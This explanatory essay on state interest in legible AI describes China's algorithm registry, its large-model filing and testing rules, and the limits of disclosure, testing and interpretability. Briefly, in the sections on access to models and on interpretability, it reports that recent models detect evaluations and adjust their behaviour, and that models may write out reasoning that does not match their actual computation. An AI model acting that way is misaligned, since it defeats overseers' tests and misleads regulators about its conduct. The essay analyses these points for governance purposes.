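# State interest in legible AI: China's algorithm registry, domestic oversight and the prospects for international norms

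## What it means for a government to make AI legible

A company in China may not offer a chatbot to the public until the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has a filing on it. Under the rules on generative AI, as summarised by the Library of Congress (2023), a provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must apply for a security assessment and file its algorithm. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, found that in practice the duty reaches every AI service open to the public. By 31 October 2026, providers had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services, and local offices had registered another 955 applications that use a model already on file, according to the CAC's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Chambers'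 *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, lists takedowns among the possible consequences of not filing, particularly for services with many users or illegal output.

Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands, among others, also keep registers of algorithms, though the duties attached to them are quite different. Governments that are rivals in most things may therefore each want AI they can understand, for their own reasons. It is unclear whether those interests could support a legibility norm, an international rule or shared expectation that AI systems be understandable to a stated observer. Much depends on what "understandable" means, because a regulator can hold a complete file on a system without knowing how it arrives at its answers.

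### Scott's idea of legibility

The standard account of legibility comes from James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist at Yale, set out to explain why states so often treat nomads, runaway slaves and other people who move around as enemies. He came to see the campaigns to settle them as attempts to make a society legible, which meant arranging the population so that officials could tax it, conscript soldiers from it and prevent rebellion. Premodern officials did this badly because they barely knew who their subjects were, what land they held or what it yielded. Permanent surnames, standard weights, land registers and censuses supplied this information by replacing varied local customs with uniform entries that a clerk in the capital could read and compare.

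Legibility is the degree to which an observer can see, record and understand a thing, and it makes little sense to call anything legible without saying to whom and in what respect. *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott's short restatement of the book, gives the example of a country road between the Connecticut towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Residents understand these names, but an ambulance dispatcher could be confused, because four other towns nearby have a Durham Road of their own. The state therefore labels the road Route 77 on its maps, which makes it legible to outsiders such as the dispatcher.

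Scott did not think legibility was bad in itself. A network of sample hospitals let American officials discover AIDS and Legionnaires' disease. But an exceptionally thorough population registry helped the Nazi occupiers map, round up and deport the Jews of Amsterdam. Officials can use a register of algorithms for similarly varied purposes, such as finding a delivery app that endangers couriers or a chatbot that strays from the official line.

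Scott compares state records to abridged maps, which show only what interests the official. He found the facts in them to be selective, written, static, aggregated and standardised. AI filings fit that description closely. China requires filings for algorithms that influence the public, so a program that only balances a factory's power load needs none. The regulator receives mostly documents, including a security self-assessment, in which the provider reports on the risks of its own system and the measures against them. Pi and colleagues count seven types of algorithm, each with its own template, and the entries add up to totals like the 1,245 above. Each filing is also static, while a company can adjust a live algorithm many times within the ten working days it has to report changes. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), which applies Scott to public-sector AI governance, argues that an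 agency can account only for what it has recorded.

Recording something also changes it. France once taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, a fair proxy for size, so peasants built houses with as few as possible. Something similar may be happening in Shenzhen, where the city pays subsidies of up to one million yuan per registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues. The number of registrations there probably reflects the subsidy as well as the size of the industry.

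Scott's concept also applies to AI in the opposite direction. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) treats machine learning as a tool that governments and other institutions use to read people, at a scale no office of clerks could match. With a filing, the state is trying to read the AI system. The same system can be used to read people and also be read by the state. For example, software that manages couriers makes them legible to their employer, and the state may want the software to be legible to regulators.

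### Four things a state can know about one system

A delivery platform might use software to assign each meal to a courier and set the number of minutes the courier has to deliver it. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) notes that China's rules on recommendation algorithms respond in part to the dangerous working conditions that such dispatch algorithms create for drivers. Scheduling algorithms are one of the seven types with their own template.

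At a minimum, legibility means that officials know a system exists and who runs it. A Chinese filing includes the company's business licence and names an employee responsible for the algorithm. A labour inspector who reads about a spate of courier accidents could use these details to find out whom to contact, but not to determine whether the software contributed to the accidents.

The inspector can know more if she has a record of what the system is for and what data trained it. Suppose the company states that the program estimates delivery times and learned to do so from two years of couriers' trips. Sheehan and Du found that the Chinese registry's user manual requires companies to give the name and source of every training dataset and to say whether the system takes in biometric or other personal information. The inspector may now suspect that the couriers in those records habitually ran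 red lights, in which case the software has learned deadlines that couriers can meet only by doing the same, but the paperwork cannot confirm this.

Behavioural testing means judging a system by its outputs on test questions, without explaining how it produces them. A regulator could give a delivery company's software a thousand invented orders, half in dry weather and half in heavy rain, and compare the minutes it allows with the time a rider needs at a legal speed. If rain makes no difference to the deadline, she has found a hazard and can order the company to remove it without knowing how the software works internally. However, her results cover only the orders she invented, which may not have included unusual conditions such as a snowstorm on a public holiday.

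Finally, officials may want to understand how the system reasons and what it plans. Dispatch software might give an order to a courier who has been riding for eleven hours, rather than one who has just started, because the second rider's battery is low or because it has learned from the data that tired couriers seldom refuse an order. It might also keep riders back in one district because it expects a rush there at noon. Plan legibility is the property that humans can understand what an AI system intends to do, and why, before it acts. This is modestly useful in a dispatch program. It matters more in an AI agent that works for hours on its own inside a company's network, because a person who can read the plan can stop a harmful step before it happens.

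Plan legibility is different from human control, the requirement that a person authorise an action or be able to stop it, though people easily confuse the two. If the platform's night manager has a button that suspends automatic assignment, she has control, even if she presses it or approves every batch of orders without knowing why the batch looks as it does. An engineer may understand exactly what the program is about to do but have no authority to stop it.

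A state may want only some of this knowledge. If a ministry just needs someone to fine, the operator's name is enough. A censor cares more about what a chatbot writes than about the computation behind it.

### Why access to a model is not understanding

If the inspector has the law behind her, why not simply demand the code?

Disclosure would be enough to make some systems legible. Courts in the United States have used COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, treats it as a case of plain secrecy. The developer guards the method as a trade secret, and any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if given access. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, which could not verify the method, allowed judges to consult the program but barred them from letting it determine a sentence. Forced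 disclosure would have solved most of the court's difficulty.

Reading the code is not enough to explain how a modern deep-learning model produces its outputs. Engineers write the program that trains the model, but the model itself is a collection of numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. In training, the program gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody chooses the value of each weight, and no single weight stands for a rule such as "allow more time in the rain". What the model has learned is spread across many weights, each of which also affects unrelated outputs. A regulator who seized the whole file might still be unable to say why the model gave one answer and not another. Often its developers could not say either, which is why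 people call such systems black boxes.

Scott's account needs amending for deep-learning models. The people of Durham knew their road well, and the state's only problem was that it had to ask them. Scott calls such an informant a "local tracker" and notes that a tracker can manipulate an official who has no other guide. AI companies play this role in AI regulation. Sheehan and Du cite a report of one meeting at which staff of ByteDance, the Chinese internet company, resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain themselves to CAC officials. However, the companies do not understand their deep-learning models either. The state can legally compel a company to disclose what it knows, but disclosure cannot give officials an understanding that the company itself lacks.

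Interpretability methods are technical methods that try to supply that understanding by explaining how a model arrives at its outputs. The inspector varies the weather and watches the deadlines, while an interpretability researcher looks inside the dispatch model for the quantity that tracks the weather, alters it, and checks whether the deadlines change as her explanation predicts. If her explanation is right, she can say something about how the model would handle the snowstorm that nobody tested. In 2022 Sheehan and Du left open whether such methods would ever be good enough for regulators to use. Researchers have since learned to identify internal patterns that correspond to particular concepts in large language models, but they can still only partly explain how a model produces a whole answer.

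The gap between testing and interpretability matters most when a model can tell a test from ordinary use. Rost reports that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, and argues that disclosure is then no longer the right remedy, even if it includes the weights and training logs. He also hypothesises that opacity changes in kind as AI outstrips its overseers, but this rests on one analyst's ratings of six cases, which exclude China. The point about tests does not depend on those ratings, because a test is evidence about later conduct only if the system behaves the same way in ordinary use, and its behaviour during the test cannot establish that.

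Interpretability also differs from plan legibility. A researcher who works out, weeks later, how a model produced an output has explained it too late for anyone to intervene. Conversely, a platform could make its dispatch software print the next hour's assignments, with reasons, and forbid any departure from them. If the printed reasons were the real ones, a supervisor would then know the plan without understanding the model's weights. That is a significant condition, because a language model can write out a chain of reasoning that does not match the computation behind its answer.

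### Legible to the state, the public or a rival

A courier on the imaginary platform and the inspector who regulates it know different things about its system. Sheehan and Du found that China's registry takes one filing for the government and another for the public, and that the public one can be nearly empty. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, describes an algorithm that adds up three kinds of popularity and multiplies the sum by an interaction rate, which an outsider could have roughly guessed. Dataset lists and self-assessments stay with the regulator. The CAC publishes its records in batches of Word documents, with no search page. The courier could learn from them that a dispatch algorithm exists, who runs it and what it is for, but not why her deadlines are so short. This fits Scott's comparison of officials to highway patrolmen in mirrored sunglasses,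 who can see out while nobody can see in. But couriers learn how the app behaves in heavy rain long before any inspector thinks of testing it.

Foreign rivals can read whatever the public can read, and may learn more from it. Pi and colleagues compiled the published batches and found 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 entities as of November 2025. About three quarters of the entities had registered only one, and Tencent had registered the most, with 33. DeepSeek, whose language model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, had first appeared in the June 2024 batch. The three researchers are academics in Germany, China and Britain who worked from public files, and an intelligence service could have done the same. It would have learned how the industry is structured but nothing about how any of the models behave. To learn that, a rival must use the product or, if the company publishes the weights,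 as some Chinese developers do, download the model and test it, which doesn't require the filing.

Governments therefore have reason to want AI to be legible to themselves but not to each other. A list of the inputs on which a domestic model fails gives the home regulator a record of safety problems, but an adversary could use it to plan attacks. Under a norm that each state should understand the AI on its own territory, states would not have to share such lists. If they also had to prove to one another that they understood their AI, someone would have to decide how much of each list to disclose.

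## How China's algorithm filing system works

Since 2022, China's algorithm filing rules have required filings for services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization", as Pi and colleagues translate it. The rules define neither term, but officials apply them to practically every public AI service. A small Beijing company that trains its own language model and wants to offer it to families as a homework tutor should therefore assume that it has to file.

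The interim measures on generative AI, 国家网信办's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. An AI tutor used only in the laboratory would therefore need no filing under these measures. How the exemption applies to products for business customers is less clear. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise's article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the filing procedure using official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. It cites industry anecdotes suggesting that officials interpret "public-facing" broadly and sometimes include products meant only for enterprise users.

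### How the duty to file grew

Filing (beian) was a routine part of Chinese administration long before regulators applied it to algorithms. They began doing so in 2021 with guiding opinions on the algorithms of internet services. The opinions were not binding, but they already gave filing a second use in enforcement, as officials were to severely punish any offences it revealed.

The provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, made filing compulsory. Under Article 24, a provider has ten working days from the start of its service to report its name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to make public. Article 27 also requires a security assessment under "relevant state provisions", which it does not name. The term "recommendation" is used broadly, and Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm,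 lists five kinds of algorithm under it, including search, ranking, scheduling and software that generates content.

Rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for generating text, images, voices and video, followed within a year. The CAC issued them with the ministries for industry and public security in November 2022, and they took effect on 10 January 2023, according to Latham & Watkins (2023). Article 19 applied the same filing procedure to these services and extended it to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology to public-facing providers. A company can therefore file one model twice, as the search company Baidu did with ERNIE, first as a service provider for its consumer app and again as technical support for its business products.

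The generative AI measures took effect on 15 August 2023, but on paper Article 17 changed little. It keeps the same trigger and the same two requirements, a security assessment and a filing under the 2022 provisions. An earlier draft referred to a different assessment, from 2018, which also involves the police. Since the final version came out, the CAC alone has enforced the measures.

In practice, though, officials added a second, much harder procedure for generative models alongside the old filing, one that no regulation had described. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise. Companies now have a written benchmark for their models in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025. Pi and colleagues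 still found no explicit legal basis for the rounds of consultation and testing that a company goes through with its local CAC office.

All these are departmental rules, which rank below national laws and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. In July 2026 the CAC published a draft revision of the State Council's general regulation on internet information services, which dates from 2000. The draft requires a security assessment from any service with public-opinion or mobilisation capacity, according to *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) by 央视新闻, the state broadcaster's news service. If it passes, that duty will have a firmer legal footing than under the CAC's own rules. The State Council planned to send a draft of a general AI law to the legislature in 2023, but in July 2026 the state planning commission was still promising to speed the law up, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026),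 the monthly bulletin of the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所.

### The ordinary filing

The Beijing company begins on the CAC's online portal, which asks for three sets of information.

The first is about the company. The company uploads its business licence, the identity papers of its legal representative and of the employee responsible for the algorithm, proof that this employee works there, a letter of commitment, and the record or licence that any website or app needs to operate in mainland China.

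The second is about the algorithm, and its main document is the security self-assessment. The CAC has seven templates for this assessment, covering personalised recommendation, information retrieval, content filtering, ranking, scheduling, generative AI offered directly to users, and generative AI supplied as technical support. The tutor needs the template for generative AI offered directly to users. All seven require measures against risk, but the risks differ. Pi and colleagues found that the templates for recommendation and ranking concentrate on bias, manipulation and the user's autonomy, while those for generative AI put national security, misinformation and harmful output first.

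The third set covers the product that uses the algorithm. The company describes every way a user can reach the algorithm and what the algorithm does in each case. It also gives the number of monthly active users, the controls for personalisation and the measures that protect minors, which matter for a homework tutor.

Bit Wise's sources described this procedure as relatively easy and largely a formality. If the CAC accepts the filing, it issues a filing number and publishes it with the names of the algorithm, the company and the application, the category, and the main purpose. The company has ten working days to report later changes, and twenty to cancel the filing if it closes a recommendation service.

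### The large-model filing

A video app with a new recommendation feed would need no further filing, but the tutor also has to go through the large-model filing. In 2024, Bit Wise's sources disagreed about how this second procedure starts. Some thought companies applied for it, while others thought they waited for the CAC to ask. Beijing now has a phone line for enquiries and applications, according to 京报网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), a local news report.

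The company must submit more paperwork this time, consisting of a new self-assessment, the model's service agreement, the rules its staff follow when annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It then creates test accounts so that officials at the provincial internet office can try the tutor before pupils use it. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced this testing to other agencies, though they could not say which. If the testers dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model with further training, known as fine-tuning, and they test it again. This can take several rounds.

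Officials had not published what they test, but everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that the content of the answers would be the main focus. So an AI tutor could make no mistakes with fractions and still be sent back for more training because of what it told a tester about modern Chinese history.

The sources also disagreed about who decides. Some believed that provincial offices ran the tests themselves, and others that they only forwarded the documents to the central CAC. The practice may vary by province. The provinces announce results as they come, and the CAC compiles them into national lists. Beijing had 325 completed filings by 28 October 2026, about a quarter of the national total.

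Officials appear to stay in touch with providers after launch, much as they do with social media platforms, but the published record shows little sign of later changes. The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice for September and October 2026 listed 133 new filings and one amendment. Developers often retrain and replace their models, so more than a thousand listed services should produce more than one amendment in two months. Either companies seldom report changes, or the CAC does not publish the routine ones.

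### Registration for applications built on a filed model

Once the tutor has its number, a textbook publisher might build it into its own app without training a model. The app sends each pupil's question to the tutor's model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and displays the reply. The publisher needs only a registration (dengji) with the local internet office. Registration is mainly for the record and involves no substantive approval in advance, presumably because officials have already tested the underlying model.

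The CAC's notice also requires the publisher of an app already on the market to display the name of the model the app uses, along with the model's filing number or the app's own registration number, in a prominent place or on the product page. A parent could then look up, for example, which company's model was marking a child's homework.

This registration is separate from the one that Chinese developers complete with the Commerce Ministry before they release models abroad, as DeepSeek and MiniMax did in October 2026, according to 联合早报's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

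### How many systems are on file

The totals from the two filing procedures measure different things, though people often quote them interchangeably. In November 2025, Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 entities in the ordinary filing. Their dataset goes back to 2022 and includes search engines, feeds and dispatch software, but generative AI has long outnumbered these. Generative services make up 67.3% of the entries, and technical support for generative AI another 20%.

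The much smaller totals in the CAC's notices cover generative services that have completed the large-model filing and, separately, applications that have registered. A public chatbot normally goes through the ordinary filing first, so it can appear in both datasets and would be counted twice if they were added together. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) points out that the CAC's totals are also not the number of models or companies.

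| Running total at the end of | Generative services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first row comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, an entry in a database of technology policy, and the second from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The February and April totals add new filings and registrations to the previous totals. Two further entries in the database, both titled *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, report 48 new filings and 46 registrations for January and February, then 72 and 49 for March and April. The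 June and August totals are the CAC's own, as reported by the financial news outlet Yicai (第一财经) in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The series is consistent up to the CAC's October count, since each total plus the next period's additions equals the next total.

Registrations have recently grown faster than filings. In 2025, providers completed 446 filings and 330 registrations. In the first ten months of 2026, they completed 497 filings and 520 registrations, with nearly half of those registrations in September and October alone. One likely reason is that more companies now build on another company's model than train their own. Another may be that the CAC spent the spring and summer pursuing unregistered applications.

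### What happens to services that do not file

The CAC runs regular clean-up campaigns called Qinglang (roughly "clear and bright"). The one that began in April 2025 targeted unfiled models, among other things, and officials had dealt with more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products by that June, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). Private platforms did much of the work. Shanghai's internet office had 15 of them, including the video site Bilibili and the shopping app Pinduoduo, remove unfiled AI products and the advertisements and tutorials for them. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review for lawyers, reports that platforms in the city took down more than 2,700 offending AI agents by June 2025. It also found that penalties across the country were mostly for poor content control and missing filings or registrations.

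The 2026 campaign listed failure to file or register a model as its first target, according to *【ＡＩ】網信辦就AI應用亂象開展四個月整治行動，關注AI數據投毒等問題* (2026), from the Hong Kong news service etnet (經濟通). A later etnet report, *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品*, says officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents in the first phase. That total also includes services with weak content filters, poisoned training data or missing labels on AI-generated material, so it does not show how many had failed to file. 星岛头条's *AI拟人化管理办法7.15实施 豆包及通义千问同日下线智能体功能* (2026) says 14,000 agents were removed in Shanghai alone, which would leave almost nothing for the rest of the country, so one of the two reports probably misstates the CAC's figures.

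App stores are a more immediate obstacle for the homework tutor than a campaign. Some stores have removed non-compliant apps on regulators' instructions and now ask for a filing number before listing new apps. During the 2026 campaign, Huawei added a dedicated check of generative AI filings to its store. A company without a number could still offer the tutor on its own website, but it would lose the usual way of getting it onto people's phones.

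The penalties in the generative AI measures themselves are fairly mild. According to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), the drafters removed the draft's fines and the power to end a service permanently. Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities first press the provider to correct the breach, and they suspend the service if the provider refuses or the breach is serious. Other laws can be harsher. According to Pi and colleagues, not filing can lead to fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability for the people responsible.

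### Registration or licensing?

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy disagree about whether China has a registration system, in which a company only has to tell the government that it has launched a chatbot, or a licensing system, in which it must wait for the government's consent and the state controls which models the public can use. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cites lawyers who observed that many AI firms merely register their security assessments with the local CAC office and need no licence before they launch. Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the 2022 study of the registry, argues that officials turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding their acceptance until a model satisfied them.

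The wording of the rules supports Zhang, since a deadline of ten working days after a service starts makes no sense for a licence. What the lawyers described to Bit Wise supports Sheehan, at least for the large-model filing, because officials get access to the model before the public does and can keep it offline until they are satisfied with its answers. One of the lawyers pointed out that a company cannot really fail, because it adjusts the model and tries again. Some companies may repeat this for a long time without ever being rejected.

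The government publishes only successful filings, which makes it hard to measure how strict the system is. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated that the country had 305 models and that about 45% of them had completed a filing. The other 55% were not necessarily refused, since academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer many of those to the public. Filings grew from 190 in August 2024 to 1,245 in October 2026, but that may reflect far more applicants rather than easier approval.

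Companies' behaviour is better evidence, and it suggests that they need approval before launch. When the authorities cleared the first batch of generative services, Baidu announced that ERNIE Bot was fully open to the public, and its competitor Baichuan opened on the day it announced its own clearance, according to Pandaily's *China Approves the First Batch of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. A firm that expected to file within ten working days of its launch would have had no reason to wait. Later practice also supports this reading. App stores ask for the filing number in advance, and enforcement campaigns treat an unfiled model as an offence. Pi and colleagues, writing in 2026, classify the whole system as pre-market approval.

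So Sheehan's reading is more accurate for a company that offers its own generative model to the public. Zhang's description still fits the ordinary filing, and it fits the registration of applications rather well. Registration, the lighter route, has also become more important since they wrote. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC could not keep up with the number of filings and was thinking of reserving the full procedure for a smaller group of high-risk models. That August the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to make large-model filing simpler and cheaper for companies. The CAC's notices contain no such division by risk, but in the autumn of 2026 most new entrants used registration and did not have to put a model of their own through the tests.

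### Companion chatbots and AI agents

If the homework company gave its tutor a name, a personality and a memory of earlier conversations with the child, it would also have to consider the newest rules, the interim measures on human-like interactive AI. The CAC and four other agencies issued these in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. On 4 July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would withdraw the agent features of Doubao and Qianwen, two of China's best-known chatbots, on the day the measures took effect. Doubao's notice attributed the withdrawal to a product adjustment, but the timing suggests that the measures contributed to the decision.

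Human-like services now appear in the generative AI filings. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted one among the 133 new filings in September and October.

China does not yet have binding rules specific to AI agents that are comparable to its generative AI measures. Agents use other software to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. On 8 May 2026, the CAC and other departments published opinions that set out principles, minimum safety requirements and a scheme for governing agents by category and level of risk. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* describes the opinions as a policy document. Agents still go through the existing filing when they contain a generative service for the public. Phone makers have also begun to file AI that runs on the handset. The CAC announced three such services in September: Honor's YOYO Claw, Xiaomi's miclaw and one from the developer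 StepFun, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026).

Phones with a built-in agent must now satisfy a second regulator, the industry ministry. On 6 November 2026 it published a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent already installed, as the state news agency Xinhua reported in 周's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). The ministry already tests telecommunications equipment before it may connect to the network, and these tests will now cover how well the agent and the device work together. *工信部为智能体终端立规*, a summary by the technology site 天极网, adds that each agent should carry a unique identity code and that a state research institute and testing bodies will build a database of agent versions and the devices they suit.

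The ministry's rule on updates is stricter than the CAC's. Under the CAC's rule, a provider can change a filed algorithm first and report the change within ten working days. The ministry requires a company to submit a plan before upgrading agents on phones already in use. The plan must state when the upgrade will happen, how many users will get it and what the agent will do for them. The company may offer the new version to everyone only after experts have assessed the plan.

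## What a filing tells the regulator and what it leaves unknown

The formula that Sheehan and Du found in the public filing for Weibo's "hot search" list adds up a topic's search, discussion and dissemination popularity, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Suppose the total is 900 for a film star's wedding and 300 for a factory fire. The wedding ranks higher if both topics have the same coefficient, but the fire ranks higher if its coefficient is more than three times the wedding's. The filing does not explain how Weibo calculates the coefficient, so almost any order of topics is consistent with the formula, and a reader cannot use it to check whether the list is honest.

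The formula also has no term for human editors, although the law requires platforms to intervene manually. Article 11 of the 2022 rules, as translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), calls for mechanisms for manual intervention and for prominent display of content with "mainstream value orientations", including in hot search terms. Article 14 forbids platforms from manipulating the same lists to influence public opinion. An editor could therefore move the factory fire down the list to comply with Article 11 or in violation of Article 14, and the public filing would look the same.

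### What only the regulator sees

The confidential file contains much more, including the named datasets and their sources, the model's architecture, the logic of the algorithm and the measures against risk, according to Pi and colleagues. Sheehan and Du also saw two further section titles in the user manual, "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism". The manual has no pictures of those pages, so outsiders do not know what companies have to write there.

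The dataset names may be the most useful part, because officials can compare them across companies. If a popular open-source dataset turned out to contain stolen medical records, the CAC could look for every provider that had listed it.

All seven templates for the security self-assessment cover risk mitigation and users' rights, according to Pi and colleagues. Only the template for scheduling algorithms requires an evaluation of the algorithm's decisions. Data security appears only in the two templates for generative AI. The self-assessment for a recommendation feed doesn't need a section on model security.

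Sheehan and Du found no sign in the manual that the registry gave the Chinese state direct access to algorithms or their source code, though some observers had assumed it did. Other reporting supported their conclusion. Officials may be able to ask for more during an inspection, since Article 28 of the 2022 provisions requires providers to give them the necessary technical and data support. It is unclear whether that support could include code.

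The ordinary procedure does not require officials to check whether the file is true. Under Article 25, they grant the filing within 30 working days if the materials are complete. A company that submits false materials can lose its filing, but the fine in serious cases is between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, a negligible amount for a company the size of Tencent. An ordinary filing number is therefore rather weak evidence that a company's documents are accurate, though it is good evidence that the company submitted them.

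### What platforms have to tell their users

The same rules give users some rights to information and control. Article 16 requires a platform to tell users about its recommendation service and publish the service's basic principles, purposes and main operating mechanisms. Article 17 lets users switch off personalized recommendations and delete the tags the platform has attached to them. It also requires an explanation when an algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests, but does not specify how detailed the explanation must be.

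China's personal information law contains a similar right for people whom an automated decision seriously affects. In the Chinese law journal article *算法透明层次论*, An Jincheng (2023) criticises that provision as too general to settle some of the key questions, including how much a company may keep secret. Zhao (2025), in a newspaper commentary, argues that transparency should stop short of trade secrets and core technical details, much as a driver has a right to know a car's safety and fuel consumption without learning how to build the engine. The comparison is reasonable, but users who read a platform's account of its own algorithm have no equivalent of the tested fuel figures that a car buyer can look up.

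Platforms began to publish more after the CAC launched a campaign against algorithm-related problems in November 2024 (Yicai Global, *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms*). Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, opened a website about its recommendation algorithm on 30 March 2025 (TechNode, *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push*, 2025). Feng's *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure* reports that the app uses the likes, follows, shares and viewing times of its more than 600 million daily users to predict what they will like. In August 2025 the internet regulator in Beijing ordered large platforms to publish the rationale, objectives and mechanisms of their algorithms, and it put the results on its own WeChat account (MLex, *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules*,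 2025).

By May 2026 the campaign had reached delivery, travel and ride-hailing apps. Fourteen platforms had made 63 changes and 139 commitments, according to TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026). The food delivery company Meituan announced 13 measures, including more transparency about how it dispatches orders and new rules on overtime and order allocation.

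These disclosures contain more than the Weibo filing, but they mostly describe a system in general terms. A user who learns that Douyin factors in how long she watches each video still cannot find out why it showed her a particular one. In May 2025, a CAC official told reporters that some of the new features were ineffective and that feeds still fell short of public expectations, according to Yicai Global.

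Regulators could also examine a platform from the user's side. Zhang Nan, Yan Tao and Zhang Teng (2024), in *如何实现"黑箱"下的算法治理？*, tracked what platforms recommended to users and found that they could measure differences in the results without seeing inside the algorithm. They propose that regulators run such tests on a large scale and infer from the results how an algorithm operates. An inspector might check Meituan's promises about overtime the same way, by recording the orders that riders receive late in a shift.

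### What the generative AI standard requires

The procedure for generative AI already includes testing. Two documents set out the tests that a company runs on its own model before officials test it. The Standardization Administration of China released the first, a technical document called TC260-003, in February 2024. The second, the national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), kept the main thresholds.

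Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight fall under "socialist core values" and include incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, sex or health. Five are commercial, such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are wrongs against individuals, such as defamation and breaches of privacy. The last two, grossly inaccurate answers and answers that don't help the user, apply to sensitive uses like medicine and finance.

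The company with the homework tutor would start with its training data. It samples each source before and after collecting from it, and must reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers the first 29 risks. It then filters all the data it has kept.

The company also has to build a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it at least once a week. Its main bank of test questions must contain at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with a minimum of 50 for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others. Those minimums add up to only 1,130 questions, so the company has considerable freedom in choosing the rest. Two more banks, with at least 500 questions each, test whether the model refuses when it should and answers when it should. The company draws its test samples from these materials.

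| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | refuses at most 5% |

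The 2025 standard calls for separate training-data samples of text, images, audio and video. The software in the table uses keywords or a classification model, which sorts content into categories.

The questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by building a tutor that declines to discuss China.

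### What a pass proves

A company that passes the test has shown that its model usually gives acceptable answers to questions of a known kind, which is useful to know about a product for children. However, the pass marks are quite permissive, since a model can give up to 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. A model that fails on one answer in twenty would average about 50 failures and would almost certainly pass.

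There is also no separate pass mark for each risk. If a bank of 2,000 questions has only the minimum of 20 on privacy, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. The tutor could reveal someone's home address in reply to all ten and lose 1% of its marks.

Rare behaviour is harder still to detect. Suppose the tutor gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 replies, at random. A test of 1,000 questions would have about a 90% chance of missing the behaviour completely (0.9999 to the power 1,000 is about 0.905). The company would need to ask about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the tutor answered a million questions a day, about 100 of those answers would be dangerous.

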